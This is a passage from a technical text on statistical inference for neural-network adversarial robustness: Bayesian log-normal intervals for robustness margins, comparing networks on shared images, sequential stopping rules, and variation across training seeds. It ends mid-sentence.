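The formula assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Craig (2013), in *Exploring Novel Ways of Using Species Sensitivity Distributions to Establish PNECs*, a report on chemical safety, points out that a weaker assumption, exchangeability, also justifies the calculation. For images, exchangeability means that the analyst would make the same prediction of ε* for each one before measuring it, even knowing which image is which. The assumption fails if the analyst knows the labels, because Bosman, Münz and colleagues found differences between digits. It holds if the analyst draws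 the images at random and ignores the labels in the analysis.

A common prior for μ and σ is proportional to 1/σ. It is flat in μ and in ln σ, so a σ between 0.1 and 0.2 is as plausible in advance as one between 0.5 and 1. This is not a true probability distribution, because its total is infinite, but with at least two different measured values the posterior is a proper one. It is proportional to

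σ^(−n−1) exp(−[(n − 1)s² + n(ȳ − μ)²] / (2σ²)),

and it splits into two familiar distributions:

- (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.
- Given σ, μ is normal with mean ȳ and standard deviation σ/√n.

The posterior also gives a prediction for a new input. Its ln ε* is normal if μ and σ are known. Averaging over the posterior turns this into

ln ε*_new = ȳ + s √(1 + 1/n) · t,

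where t follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the root, the 1 stands for the differences between inputs and the 1/n for the uncertainty about μ. The uncertainty about σ makes the tails heavier than those of a normal distribution.

In network A, with μ = −3.2 and σ = 0.5, an input has a 0.7% chance of failing by ε = 0.012. An analyst who doesn't know the parameters but has a sample of 100 inputs with ȳ = −3.2 and s = 0.5 should predict 0.8%. With the same ȳ and s from only 10 inputs, the prediction rises to 2.2%. The best-fitting curve is the same for both samples, but with 10 inputs, uncertainty about the parameters triples the predicted risk.

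### The interval for a margin

The posterior of the log margin, θ = μ + z_p σ, follows from the two distributions above. Let V be a chi-square variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom and Z an independent standard normal variable. Then the posterior is the distribution of

σ = s / √(V/(n − 1)) and μ = ȳ − σZ/√n.

(The minus sign makes no difference, since Z is symmetric around zero.) Substituting these into θ and rearranging gives

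(ȳ − θ) / (s/√n) = (Z − z_p√n) / √(V/(n − 1)).

The right-hand side is the same noncentral t variable as in the confidence interval, with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a shift of −z_p√n. Its middle 95% therefore gives the same limits, which are 0.015 and 0.021 for the sample of 100 from network A.

Ecotoxicologists have long known this result, because they face the same statistical problem. They measure the concentration at which a chemical harms each of several species, then estimate the concentration that is hazardous to 5% of all species. *Uncertainty of the Hazardous Concentration and Fraction Affected* (Aldenberg and Jaworska, 2000) reports 90% intervals for cadmium, computed from data on seven soil organisms. The noncentral t formula gave 0.038 to 2.112 micrograms per gram. Evaluating the posterior on a fine grid of values for μ and σ gave a Bayesian interval of 0.038 to 2.111. The paper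 also proves that the two methods agree exactly for the normal model.

The two intervals have the same limits but mean different things. An analyst who accepts the 1/σ prior may read the confidence interval as a probability statement, and the credible interval has 95% coverage in repeated samples, provided that ε* is log-normal. The equality of the limits depends on this prior and on exactly measured values.

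The same posterior gives probabilities for both margins and robust accuracy. The 5% margin lies below a perturbation size ε exactly when more than 5% of the inputs fail by ε, so the two events have the same probability. For network A and 100 inputs, the 90% interval for the margin starts at 0.0156, so there is a 95% probability that at most 5% of the inputs fail by 0.0156.

At the median estimate of the margin, by contrast, the share of failures could be well above 5%. Aldenberg and Jaworska calculated a 90% interval for this share that depends only on the sample size. The interval runs from 2.9% to 8.2% with 100 measurements, from 1.7% to 11.8% with 30, and from 0.6% to 20% with 10. If an engineer uses the median estimate from 10 images as a 5% margin, the network may therefore fail on a fifth of its inputs at perturbations of that size.

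### Intervals by simulation

Few summaries of a robustness distribution have an interval formula as convenient as the one for a quantile. Simulation gives an interval for any of them:

1. Take the logarithms of the measured values and compute ȳ and s.
2. Draw V from a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and set σ = s √((n − 1)/V).
3. Draw μ from a normal distribution with mean ȳ and standard deviation σ/√n.
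4. Compute the summary of interest from this μ and σ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and sort the results. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% credible interval.

Each draw defines a complete robustness distribution. Suppose that, for the sample of 100 from network A, a draw has V = 110 and μ one standard deviation above ȳ. Then σ = 0.474 and μ = −3.153, which gives a 5% margin of 0.0196 and robust accuracies of 99.6% at ε = 0.012 and 55.6% at ε = 0.04. The next draw gives three different values. Plotting the curves from a hundred draws shows the uncertainty at every perturbation size. Aldenberg and Jaworska call this a "spaghetti plot".

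For robust accuracy at 0.012, the simulated interval is about 98.0% to 99.8%. Using only the count of inputs that pass at 0.012 (99 of 100) and a uniform prior would give 94.6% to 99.8%. The simulated interval is about a third as wide because the log-normal model uses all 100 ε* values to estimate the shape of the curve, including those far above 0.012. Most of the extra precision therefore comes from the assumed shape of the lower tail.

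The average of the draws can be misleading because the posterior mean may be infinite. Gardini, Trivisano and Fabrizi (2020), in *Bayesian inference for quantiles of the log-normal distribution*, showed that this happens for log-normal quantiles under several popular priors, including a uniform prior on σ. It also happens under the 1/σ prior. For a given σ, averaging exp(μ + z_p σ) over μ introduces a factor of exp(σ²/(2n)), which grows faster than the posterior probability of very large σ shrinks. Fabrizi and Trivisano (2012), in *Bayesian Estimation of Log-Normal Means with Finite Quadratic Expected Loss*, had found the same problem for the mean of a log-normal distribution, which here is the average minimal distortion.

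A simulation with 100 inputs won't reveal the problem, because the values of σ that cause it are too rare to appear among the draws. The computed average looks stable but does not estimate anything. The analyst should report the median and the ends of the interval, which are always finite.

### Censored values and earlier networks

The Bayesian calculation has practical advantages when the data are censored or when the analyst has relevant information from other networks.

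If the verifier gives only a range from a to b for an input, the likelihood uses the probability F(b) − F(a) instead of the density, as in the section on measurement. The posterior then has no simple formula, but it has only two parameters, so a computer can evaluate it on a grid. At each combination of, say, 200 values of μ and 200 of ln σ, the analyst multiplies the prior by all the interval probabilities, then draws pairs with probabilities proportional to these products. The pairs replace steps 1 to 3 of the simulation. The calculation takes seconds and avoids the large-sample approximation behind the frequentist likelihood interval, but it still relies on the same assumption about time-outs.

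The noncentral t formula is so easy to use that it is tempting to ignore the censoring. Craig illustrates the formula with data on eight species, then notes that it should not have been used because two of the values are censored.

The upper bounds from attacks never rule out extremely low robustness, and a Bayesian analysis does not solve this problem. With a prior that is flat in μ, the posterior has an infinite integral, so it is not a valid distribution. A proper prior makes the posterior valid, but the lower end of the interval then comes from the prior. If the analyst treats the attack distances as exact, the interval describes those distances and not ε*. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, which attacks can only estimate.

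Information from other networks is most useful for estimating σ. In a small sample, s varies a lot by chance, while the true spread may be fairly similar from one network to the next. Craig reports this pattern for chemicals, where the spread between species varies less from chemical to chemical than small samples suggest. There is only slight evidence of the same pattern in networks. If ε* is log-normal, the means and standard deviations that Bosman and colleagues published for net_256x2, net_256x6 and nn correspond to σ of about 0.39, 0.47 and 0.66.

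An analyst can express such knowledge as a prior guess s₀ for σ with a weight of ν₀ degrees of freedom, which makes it count like the spread of ν₀ + 1 earlier inputs. The posterior keeps its form. The degrees of freedom rise from n − 1 to n − 1 + ν₀, and s² becomes the weighted average

((n − 1)s² + ν₀s₀²) / (n − 1 + ν₀).

With s₀ = 0.5 and ν₀ = 20, the prior gives a 95% probability that σ lies between 0.38 and 0.72, a range that includes all three values above. Choosing ν₀ by eye is crude. A hierarchical model, covered in a later section, estimates it from the networks.

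### How much the prior matters

The table gives 90% credible intervals for network A's 5% margin, whose true value is 0.0179. Every sample has ȳ = −3.2 and s = 0.5, so the differences within a column come only from the prior. All four priors are flat in μ.

| Prior for σ | 10 inputs | 30 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/σ | 0.0095 to 0.0245 | 0.0134 to 0.0218 | 0.0156 to 0.0201 |
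| Uniform | 0.0083 to 0.0239 | 0.0131 to 0.0216 | 0.0155 to 0.0200 |
| Guess of 0.5, weight 20 | 0.0123 to 0.0237 | 0.0142 to 0.0215 | 0.0157 to 0.0200 |
| Guess of 0.25, weight 20 | 0.0178 to 0.0280 | 0.0169 to 0.0239 | 0.0167 to 0.0210 |

With 10 inputs, the choice between two supposedly neutral priors matters. The uniform prior gives more weight to large values of σ than the 1/σ prior does, and this reduces the lower end of the interval by 13%. With 100 inputs, the difference is below 1%.

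A good guess narrows the interval by about a quarter at 10 inputs and by very little at 100. It helps most when verification is so slow that the analyst can test only a few inputs.

A bad prior harms the estimate more than a good one improves it. The prior in the last row puts σ between 0.19 and 0.36 with 95% probability, although the true value is 0.5. An analyst might base such a prior on adversarially trained networks, whose critical sizes may cluster near the training radius, and then use it for a conventionally trained one. With 10 inputs, nearly the whole interval lies above the true margin. With 100 inputs, the estimate is still about 6% too high.

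This error overstates robustness, and an analyst who looks only at the width of the interval won't notice it, because for all three sample sizes the bad guess gives a narrower interval than the 1/σ prior does. An analyst can check for it by comparing s with the range that the prior allows for σ. Here s is 0.5, far outside that range, which is a clear warning at 100 inputs and a weaker one at 10. Reporting the interval from the 1/σ prior next to the informed one also shows how much of the precision comes from the prior.

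How the analyst turns past data into a prior may matter less than which data go into it. Gardini and colleagues analysed ten measurements of workers' exposure to a solvent with two differently shaped priors, both based on the same past exposure studies. The upper 95% limit for the 95% quantile was 223 parts per million with one prior and 220 with the other.

They also developed a prior that keeps the posterior mean finite and tested it on simulated small samples. For upper quantiles, this prior gave shorter intervals than the noncentral t formula while keeping the nominal coverage, but for the 5% quantile they found no relevant difference in width. Robustness margins are lower quantiles, so a refined vague prior is unlikely to reduce the number of verification queries by much. Intervals from a prior tuned to minimise the average squared error of the estimate covered the true value less often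 than they should.

### Doubt about the family

All these intervals assume that ε* has a log-normal distribution. The posterior describes uncertainty only about μ and σ, so the intervals do not account for the possibility that ε* has another kind of distribution. Changing the prior for μ and σ does not fix this, because every curve in the posterior would still be log-normal.

Suppose ε* actually follows the Weibull curve with the same quartiles as network A. In a typical sample of 100 inputs, the logarithm of ε* then has a mean of −3.25 and a standard deviation of 0.55. The log-normal analysis gives a 95% credible interval of 0.013 to 0.018 for the 5% margin, which contains the true value of 0.0139. For the share of inputs that fail by ε = 0.005, the interval is 0.001% to 0.08%, but the true share is 0.47%, about six times the upper limit.

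This problem may explain why Kielhöfer's Bayesian intervals had low coverage for net_256x4, the network that failed the log-normal test. His stopping rule may also have contributed.

To account for uncertainty about which family is right, the analyst has to give each candidate a prior probability, such as 50% for the log-normal and 50% for the Weibull. The data update these probabilities, and the simulation then draws a family first and its parameters second. The resulting interval still doesn't account for families the analyst did not consider. If the sample contains few fragile inputs, the data may also barely change the initial 50–50 split.

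## When do the data show that one network is more robust than another?

The answer depends on what "more robust" means, because one network can be more robust than another on typical inputs but less robust on its most fragile ones. In a second invented network, B, ln ε* is normal with mean −3.0 and standard deviation 0.7, compared with −3.2 and 0.5 in network A. B's typical input therefore withstands a larger perturbation, but robustness varies more across B's inputs.

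| Measure | Network A | Network B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness margin at 1% | 0.013 | 0.010 | A |
| Robustness margin at 5% | 0.018 | 0.016 | A |
| Median of ε* | 0.041 | 0.050 | B |
| Average minimal distortion | 0.046 | 0.064 | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.012 | 99.3% | 97.9% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 0.04 | 51.5% | 62.3% | B |

The two distribution functions cross at ε = 0.025, where each network fails on 16% of its inputs. Network A has higher robust accuracy for smaller perturbations, and network B for larger ones. The distribution functions of two real networks, net and relu_4_1024, cross in the same way.

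### What "more robust" can mean

If one network has the higher robust accuracy at every ε, it is ahead on all the measures in the table. For example, Bosman and colleagues show that relu_4_1024 was more robust than nn at all perturbation sizes on the training images. Fitted log-normal curves will rarely show such a lead at every ε, because two curves with different values of σ always cross somewhere. If B had a σ of 0.52 instead of 0.7, the curves would cross at an ε of about 0.0003, where almost no inputs fail for either network. It is therefore more sensible to claim that one network is more robust over a stated range of perturbation sizes.

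We can also draw an image at random and see which network withstands the larger change to it. The result depends on how the two networks' ε* values vary together across images, which the two distribution functions do not show. B has the larger ε* on 59% of images if the values are independent, and on 63% if their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5.

The application should determine the measure of robustness, and the analyst should choose it before seeing the data. Otherwise, if network A has the larger 5% margin and network B has the larger median, the analyst can report whichever measure favors the network they prefer.

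### Measuring both networks on the same images

An image that is fragile for one network is often fragile for another. Bosman and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the ε* values of their twelve conventionally trained MNIST networks, using only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. A rank correlation is 1 if the images have the same order of ε* values for both networks and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.55 on training images (range 0.18 to 0.82) and 0.39 on test images (range 0.13 to 0.72). Networks with similar architectures tended to have higher correlations.

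This correlation makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the analyst measures both networks on the same n images and computes d = ln ε*_B − ln ε*_A for each image. The average of d has the standard error

√((σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n),

where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms. For A and B and 100 images, it is 0.086 if ρ = 0, which is also the value for two separate sets of images. With ρ = 0.5 it falls to 0.062, because an unusually fragile image lowers both values and partly cancels out of the difference.

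If both distributions are log-normal, the average of d estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two medians. In a typical sample this average is 0.2, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.45 with separate images and from 1.08 to 1.38 with shared ones. Sharing images requires no extra verification queries, since the analyst has to measure each network on some set of images anyway.

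The gain from pairing varies between pairs of networks. On the test images, the correlation between net and relu_4_1024 is only 0.13, so pairing would hardly help there, but for net and net_256x4 it is 0.42. Training images can overstate the gain. For relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, the correlation is 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images.

Pairing also works for robust accuracy at one perturbation size. In a typical sample of 100 images with ρ = 0.5, about 40 withstand a perturbation of 0.04 on both networks, 26 on neither, 22 only on B and 12 only on A. The first two groups don't favour either network, so the test uses only the other 34 images. If the networks were equally good, each of these images would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 would occur about 12% of the time. These counts are weak evidence for B. The logarithms for the same 100 images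 give much stronger evidence, with an average difference of 3.2 standard errors, but that evidence is about the medians rather than robust accuracy at 0.04.

Pairing does not remove the bias from verification gaps, which lowers the recorded values more for a network that is harder to verify.

### Images that only one network classifies correctly

Because robustness distributions leave out misclassified images, two networks may be compared on different sets of images, as in the comparisons by Kielhöfer and colleagues. With the test images of Bosman and colleagues, the effect would be small for most pairs, because eleven of the twelve networks classified at least 95 of the 100 images correctly. The other network, nn, classified only 76 correctly, so its distribution may be based on easier images than those of the other networks.

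Using only the images that both networks classify correctly tests them on the same images and allows their results to be paired. However, the result then describes only this shared set, and a network's score depends on which network it is compared with. A comparison with nn excludes at least 24 of the 100 test images. If the other network is fragile on those images, it appears more robust than it does when compared with a more accurate network.

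The other option is to give misclassified images an ε* of zero, as Siedel and colleagues do. Suppose A classifies 98% of all inputs correctly and B only 80%. Robust accuracy at 0.04, computed over all inputs, is then 50.5% for A and 49.8% for B, so B is no longer ahead. This comparison is better for choosing a network to use, because an input that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation is also a failure. The shared set is better for studying robustness separately from accuracy.

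### The experiment with pairs of MNIST networks

Kielhöfer and colleagues tested how many inputs an analyst needs to find the network with the larger 5% margin. For each pair of their three networks, they computed a 95% confidence interval for each network and judged one to have the larger margin only if the intervals did not overlap. They used the same repeated samples as in their comparison of interval widths.

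In the paper's data, net and relu_4_1024 had equal margins, both larger than that of net_256x4. The log-normal intervals reliably identified the more robust network with about 100 or more inputs, and the rank intervals did so with about 200 or more. Both methods were much more likely to be inconclusive than to pick the wrong network.

With fewer than 20 inputs, the rank intervals did badly, often indicating that one of the two equal networks was more robust. The ranks alone are enough to cause this error. With 10 inputs per network, each interval ends at the third smallest value, so the two intervals separate whenever the three smallest of all 20 values belong to the same network. For two networks with identical distributions and separate samples, the intervals separate 21% of the time with 10 inputs each and 0.5% of the time with 100.

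The number of inputs needed to compare two networks depends on how far apart their margins are, so the finding that 100 are enough does not apply to every pair. If both networks have a σ of 0.5, testing each on its own set of 100 images gives an 80% chance of a verdict when one margin is about 1.5 times the other. The margins of A and B differ by a factor of only 1.14, and the same rule would require about 1,340 images per network.

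The experiment shows how quickly the intervals reproduce the order of net_256x4 and relu_4_1024 in the data. It does not show that this order is correct, since Kielhöfer's thesis ranks the two networks in the opposite order.

### Why separate intervals are a strict test

Many researchers compare two estimates by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared this method with the standard significance test. Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing for a difference at the 5% level.

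Suppose the two estimates have independent errors and the same standard error s. Their 95% intervals are separate only if the estimates differ by more than 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s. The standard error of the difference is √2 s rather than 2s, because the two errors often partly cancel. Requiring separate intervals therefore means requiring a difference of more than 3.92/√2 = 2.77 standard errors, whereas a standard test at the 5% level requires 1.96. If the networks were equally robust, their estimates would differ by more than 2.77 standard errors only 0.6% of the time.

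MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013) got a similar result in *Contrasting Diversity Values* when they simulated log-normal data. In one typical setting, the 95% intervals of two samples from the same population failed to overlap in 0.5% of 10,000 trials. With 84% intervals the rate was about 5%, so they recommend that level for judging by overlap. Their simulated distributions were nearly symmetric, with a σ of at most 0.06, but the calculation above holds for any σ as long as the estimates' errors are close to normal.

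The 84% rule fails if both networks are tested on the same images. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to s, and the 95% intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 3.92 standard errors. Two equally robust networks would show a difference this large in less than 0.01% of comparisons. Each interval is computed from one network's values alone, so the overlap rule doesn't use the extra precision from pairing.

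It is better to compute a single interval for the difference in robustness and check whether it contains zero. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) gives an example of two systems that differ in accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 5.7 points. The interval excludes zero, so this is evidence that the first system is more accurate, and the interval also shows how large its advantage may be.

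For a robustness margin, the analyst can get such an interval by bootstrapping. Each round draws images with replacement, keeps both networks' values for every drawn image, and computes the difference between the two log margins. The middle 95% of these differences is an approximate interval. This works reasonably well at moderate sample sizes if the margins come from a log-normal fit, but needs more data if they come from sample quantiles.

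The next table gives the number of images needed per network to have an 80% chance of reaching a verdict on A and B, if the log-normal model is correct and the errors are approximately normal.

| Rule | B has the higher median | A has the higher 5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two 95% intervals separate, different images | 240 | 1,340 |
| 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, different images | 145 | 820 |
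| 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, same images, ρ = 0.5 | 77 | 540 |

Each image takes three and a half hours of processor time per network, so the overlap rule would take about 9,500 hours for the 5% margin and the paired comparison about 3,800.

Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two networks are equally robust. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this inference as a common misreading. To support a claim of equality, the analyst has to choose a tolerance, such as 10%, and show that the whole interval for the ratio of the margins lies within that tolerance of 1. For two networks like A, tested on separate images, this takes about 500 images per network even if the two estimates coincide.

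### Adding images until there is a winner

Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend measuring more images and recomputing the intervals until they separate, which saves computing time when the difference is large. They argue that the network identified this way is very likely the more robust one, but their experiment measured the error at each sample size separately. An analyst who follows their advice checks several sample sizes and makes an error if the intervals separate wrongly at any of them.

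Statisticians call this problem peeking. In *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a simulation tested a fair coin for bias at the 5% level after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. In 16.5% of the runs, at least one of the five tests found a bias. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps a website experiment running until the result is significant will eventually find a difference between two identical versions of a page.

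Repeated looks affect the overlap rule less because it is so strict at a single look. The next table gives the approximate chance of wrongly declaring one of two equally robust networks the winner, assuming equally spaced looks and independent errors.

| Number of looks | 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | Two 95% intervals separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 14% | 2% |
| 20 | 25% | 4% |

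With up to 20 looks, the advice is therefore safer than it seems, provided the intervals have their nominal coverage. Checking after every image from 10 to 850 would raise the error of the overlap rule to roughly 8%. The advice is riskier with rank intervals, because an analyst who starts with 10 images already has a 21% chance of finding a false winner at the first look. With log-normal intervals, if the family is wrong and distorts the two margins differently, the intervals of two equally robust networks will eventually separate, because they keep narrowing around the wrong values.

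The simplest remedy is to fix the number of images in advance. If that is too wasteful, the analyst can plan a few looks at the data and use a stricter threshold at each, as medical researchers do in clinical trials. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the two classic versions. For five equally spaced looks and a total false-positive rate of 5%, Pocock's method requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04, so the study rarely stops early but loses little power if it runs to the end. A later extension, alpha spending, lets the analyst change the timing of the looks.

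Anytime-valid methods go further and let the analyst check the results after every image and stop for any reason. One such method works like a series of bets, in which the analyst starts with a score of 1 and goes through the images in random order. The score rises by 25% if B has the larger ε* on an image, falls by 25% if A does, and stays the same if they tie. If both networks are equally likely to win on each image, the expected score never changes, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore stop and declare B the winner as soon as the score reaches 20. With B ahead on 63% of images, this takes roughly 100 images on average. The method needs no distribution family, but it only establishes that B wins on more images than A, not which network has the larger 5% margin.

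For margins, the analyst can use the confidence sequences that Howard and Ramdas (2019) developed in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true quantile. Like the rank interval, each one runs between two sorted values and assumes no parametric family. If the analyst computes a 97.5% sequence for each network and declares a winner only once the two intervals no longer overlap, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks.

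This guarantee requires many more images in the lower tail. With Howard and Ramdas's closed formula, the lower end of a 95% sequence for the 5% margin stays at zero until about 570 images, whereas the lower end of an ordinary rank interval rises above zero at 72. With 1,000 images from network A, the sequence gives 0.014 to 0.021, about three times the width of the ordinary interval. Tuning the method to a planned sample size narrows the sequence somewhat. For measurements as slow as these, a few planned looks are usually better.

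Mathieu (2025), in *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals*, applied the idea to the overlap rule for averages of bounded quantities. His procedure stops when two anytime-valid intervals no longer overlap. It also stops if they overlap and together span less than a difference chosen in advance, and then treats the two averages as equal. Without this second condition, a comparison of two nearly equal networks could go on indefinitely. The method could compare average minimal distortions, which are bounded because the grid of perturbation sizes has an upper limit. For margins, the method in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) could be used to turn a bootstrap test into an anytime-valid one.

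Analysts should report how they decided to stop collecting data, whatever method they use. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that peeking may be hard to detect from the data alone.

### The probability that one network is more robust

A Bayesian analysis directly gives the probability that A's margin is larger than B's. Extending the simulation from the previous section, the analyst draws μ and σ for each network from its posterior, computes both margins, and repeats this 10,000 times. The share of draws in which A's margin is larger estimates the posterior probability. If both networks share the same images, the model also has to include the correlation between the two logarithms, for instance by treating them as a pair from a bivariate normal distribution.

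For typical samples of 100 images and vague priors, the probabilities are approximately as follows:

| Quantile | Probability that A is higher, different images | Same images, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 97% |
| 5% | 84% | 88% |
| 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 1% | below 0.1% |

So the same data make it nearly certain that B has the higher median and fairly likely that A has the higher 5% margin. The probability that A is higher is even greater at the 1% margin, although a sample of 100 contains only about one value below it. This apparent certainty comes mostly from assuming log-normal distributions, whose curves diverge there.

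The probability that one network is more robust than another can be high even when its advantage is small. With different images, the probability that A's 5% margin exceeds B's by more than 10% is only about 60%. Analysts should also report this probability, which they can compute from the same draws, especially if the more robust network is slower or less accurate.

According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), planned peeking does not affect Bayesian inference if the prior expresses what the analyst believed before seeing any data. The posterior after 100 images is the same whether or not the analyst looked at it after 50. But peeking can still make the analyst more likely to declare a false winner between two equally robust networks. With vague priors, a posterior probability above 97.5% that one network is more robust corresponds closely to a significant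 difference in a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. If the networks are equally robust, an analyst who looks up to five times and stops as soon as either network passes that threshold will therefore declare a false winner about 14% of the time, the same rate as with the test.

### Ranking many networks

Twelve networks form 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally robust, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about three false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the difference between two networks must be significant at the 0.08% level, which requires a gap of 3.4 standard errors. This limits the chance of even one false claim to 5%. A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all the differences reported. Johari and colleagues show how to combine this option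 with continuous monitoring.

The network with the highest estimate also tends to look more robust than it is. If twelve networks were all like A and the analyst measured each on 100 different images, the largest of the twelve estimated 5% margins would be about 13% too high on average. Measuring that network again on new images removes this bias.

In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst can rank the networks by robustness in each posterior draw and report how often each comes first. If one network comes first in 40% of draws, another in 35% and the rest in the remaining 25%, the data do not establish which is the most robust. A list sorted by estimated margin would not show this uncertainty.

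Ranking by the share of images won has a problem of its own. Suppose three networks have these values of ε* on three images:

| Image | Network C | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

C beats D on two of the three images, D beats E on two, and E beats C on two, so no ranking fits all three results. Yet the three networks have identical robustness distributions. Ranking by margin, median or mean can't produce such a cycle, because each gives every network a single number.

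When verification time is short, the analyst can measure some networks less often than others. Howard and Ramdas's algorithm concentrates measurements on the candidates that could still have the best quantile. In their simulations, it needed between a fiftieth and a fifth as many samples as earlier methods. Applied to robustness margins, it would soon stop measuring clearly weaker networks.

These comparisons are all between particular trained networks, not architectures or training methods, because *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* found very large differences between training runs.

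## How much does robustness vary from one network to another?

Training runs differ even when only the random seed changes. A claim about an architecture or a training method, unlike one about a single trained network, therefore has to account for variation between runs.

### Ten networks that differ in their seed

Le and Cao measured these differences in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small residual networks (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) on MNIST and another ten on Mars Frost, a NASA data set for deciding whether a picture of the Martian surface shows frost. They first reduced the Mars Frost pictures to grey images of 28 × 28 pixels. They stopped training a network when it reached a test accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars Frost.

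For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per query. The robust count is the number of these images for which it proved that no change of at most ε in l∞ alters the prediction. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this count over ten networks. The last column gives the correlation, across the ten networks, between the counts on the first 50 images and the other 50.

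| Data set | ε | Mean certified | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars Frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% |
| Mars Frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars Frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 45.5% |
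| Mars Frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% |

(One passage of the paper gives 96.3% and 45.5% as the correlations for the two data sets, but its table of results and its introduction put the lowest values at 96.6% and 31.1%.)

The MNIST networks' accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified shares at ε = 0.007 have a standard deviation of 28.9 points, which Le and Cao stress is about 500 times as large. The ratio is this large partly because every run was stopped at the same accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together. Stopping this way may also mean that some networks trained longer than others, so the seed would not be the only difference between them.

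### The comparison with published improvements

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 percentage points. These improvements are all smaller than the largest standard deviation on either data set, so Le and Cao call them unconvincing.

The evidence for this is strong on MNIST and weak on Mars Frost. The standard deviation of 11.8 points for Mars Frost is the largest of six. The other five are at most 6.3, which is less than the improvement in five of the 11 papers. A chi-square test of whether the true standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points gave a p-value of 0.046, but only for that largest figure. A standard deviation estimated from ten networks is also imprecise. If the counts are roughly normal, the 95% interval around 11.8 runs from 8.1 to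 21.5.

The surveyed papers mostly propose ways to train networks for provable robustness, whereas Le and Cao trained theirs conventionally. These data therefore can't show whether networks trained with the specialised methods vary more or less between seeds than conventionally trained ones.

A standard deviation also isn't the right yardstick for an improvement until one knows how many networks the authors trained. With k networks per method and a standard deviation of s between seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

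s √(2/k).

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 9.85-point improvement. They would need about 135 networks per method if the standard deviation across networks, s, is 28.9 points, but only six or seven if s is 6. Papers that report a single run per method have too few in both cases.

### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

The correlations in the table show whether a network that does well on one set of images also does well on another. Le and Cao conclude that this depends heavily on the data set, since the correlation is strong on MNIST and often weak on Mars Frost.

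There is a simpler reading. With only 50 images, chance can move a network's certified share by up to about 7 points. On MNIST the networks differ by far more than that, so the same ones come out ahead in both halves. On Mars Frost they differ by less, and chance hides much of the order. More images would reduce this noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how the reliability of a test grows with its length, a correlation of r between two halves becomes

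kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

with k times as many images. The weakest correlation, 31.1%, would rise to about 82% with 500 images in each half. It is also very uncertain, because a correlation of 31.1% from ten networks has a 95% interval of roughly −40% to 79%.

Le and Cao advise against picking the seed with the highest certified robustness, since this amounts to tuning the seed. Their advice is right when making a claim about a method. But their MNIST results suggest that training ten networks, keeping the best and measuring it again on new images should work well for someone who needs one robust digit classifier.

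### A model for many networks

A hierarchical model separates the differences between inputs from the differences between networks. Each network j has its own log-normal distribution of ε*, and its parameters are themselves draws from a common distribution. In the simplest version all networks share the same σ, and for input i

ln ε*_ij = μ_j + σ z_ij, with μ_j = m + τ u_j,

where the z_ij and u_j are independent standard normal variables. The median ε* of network j is exp(μ_j), so τ describes how much the medians vary. If we draw both a network and an input at random, the two variances add up:

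Var(ln ε*) = τ² + σ².

The networks' share of the total is ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This model links the variation in ε* to the variation in robust accuracy. Averaged over networks, robust accuracy at ε is

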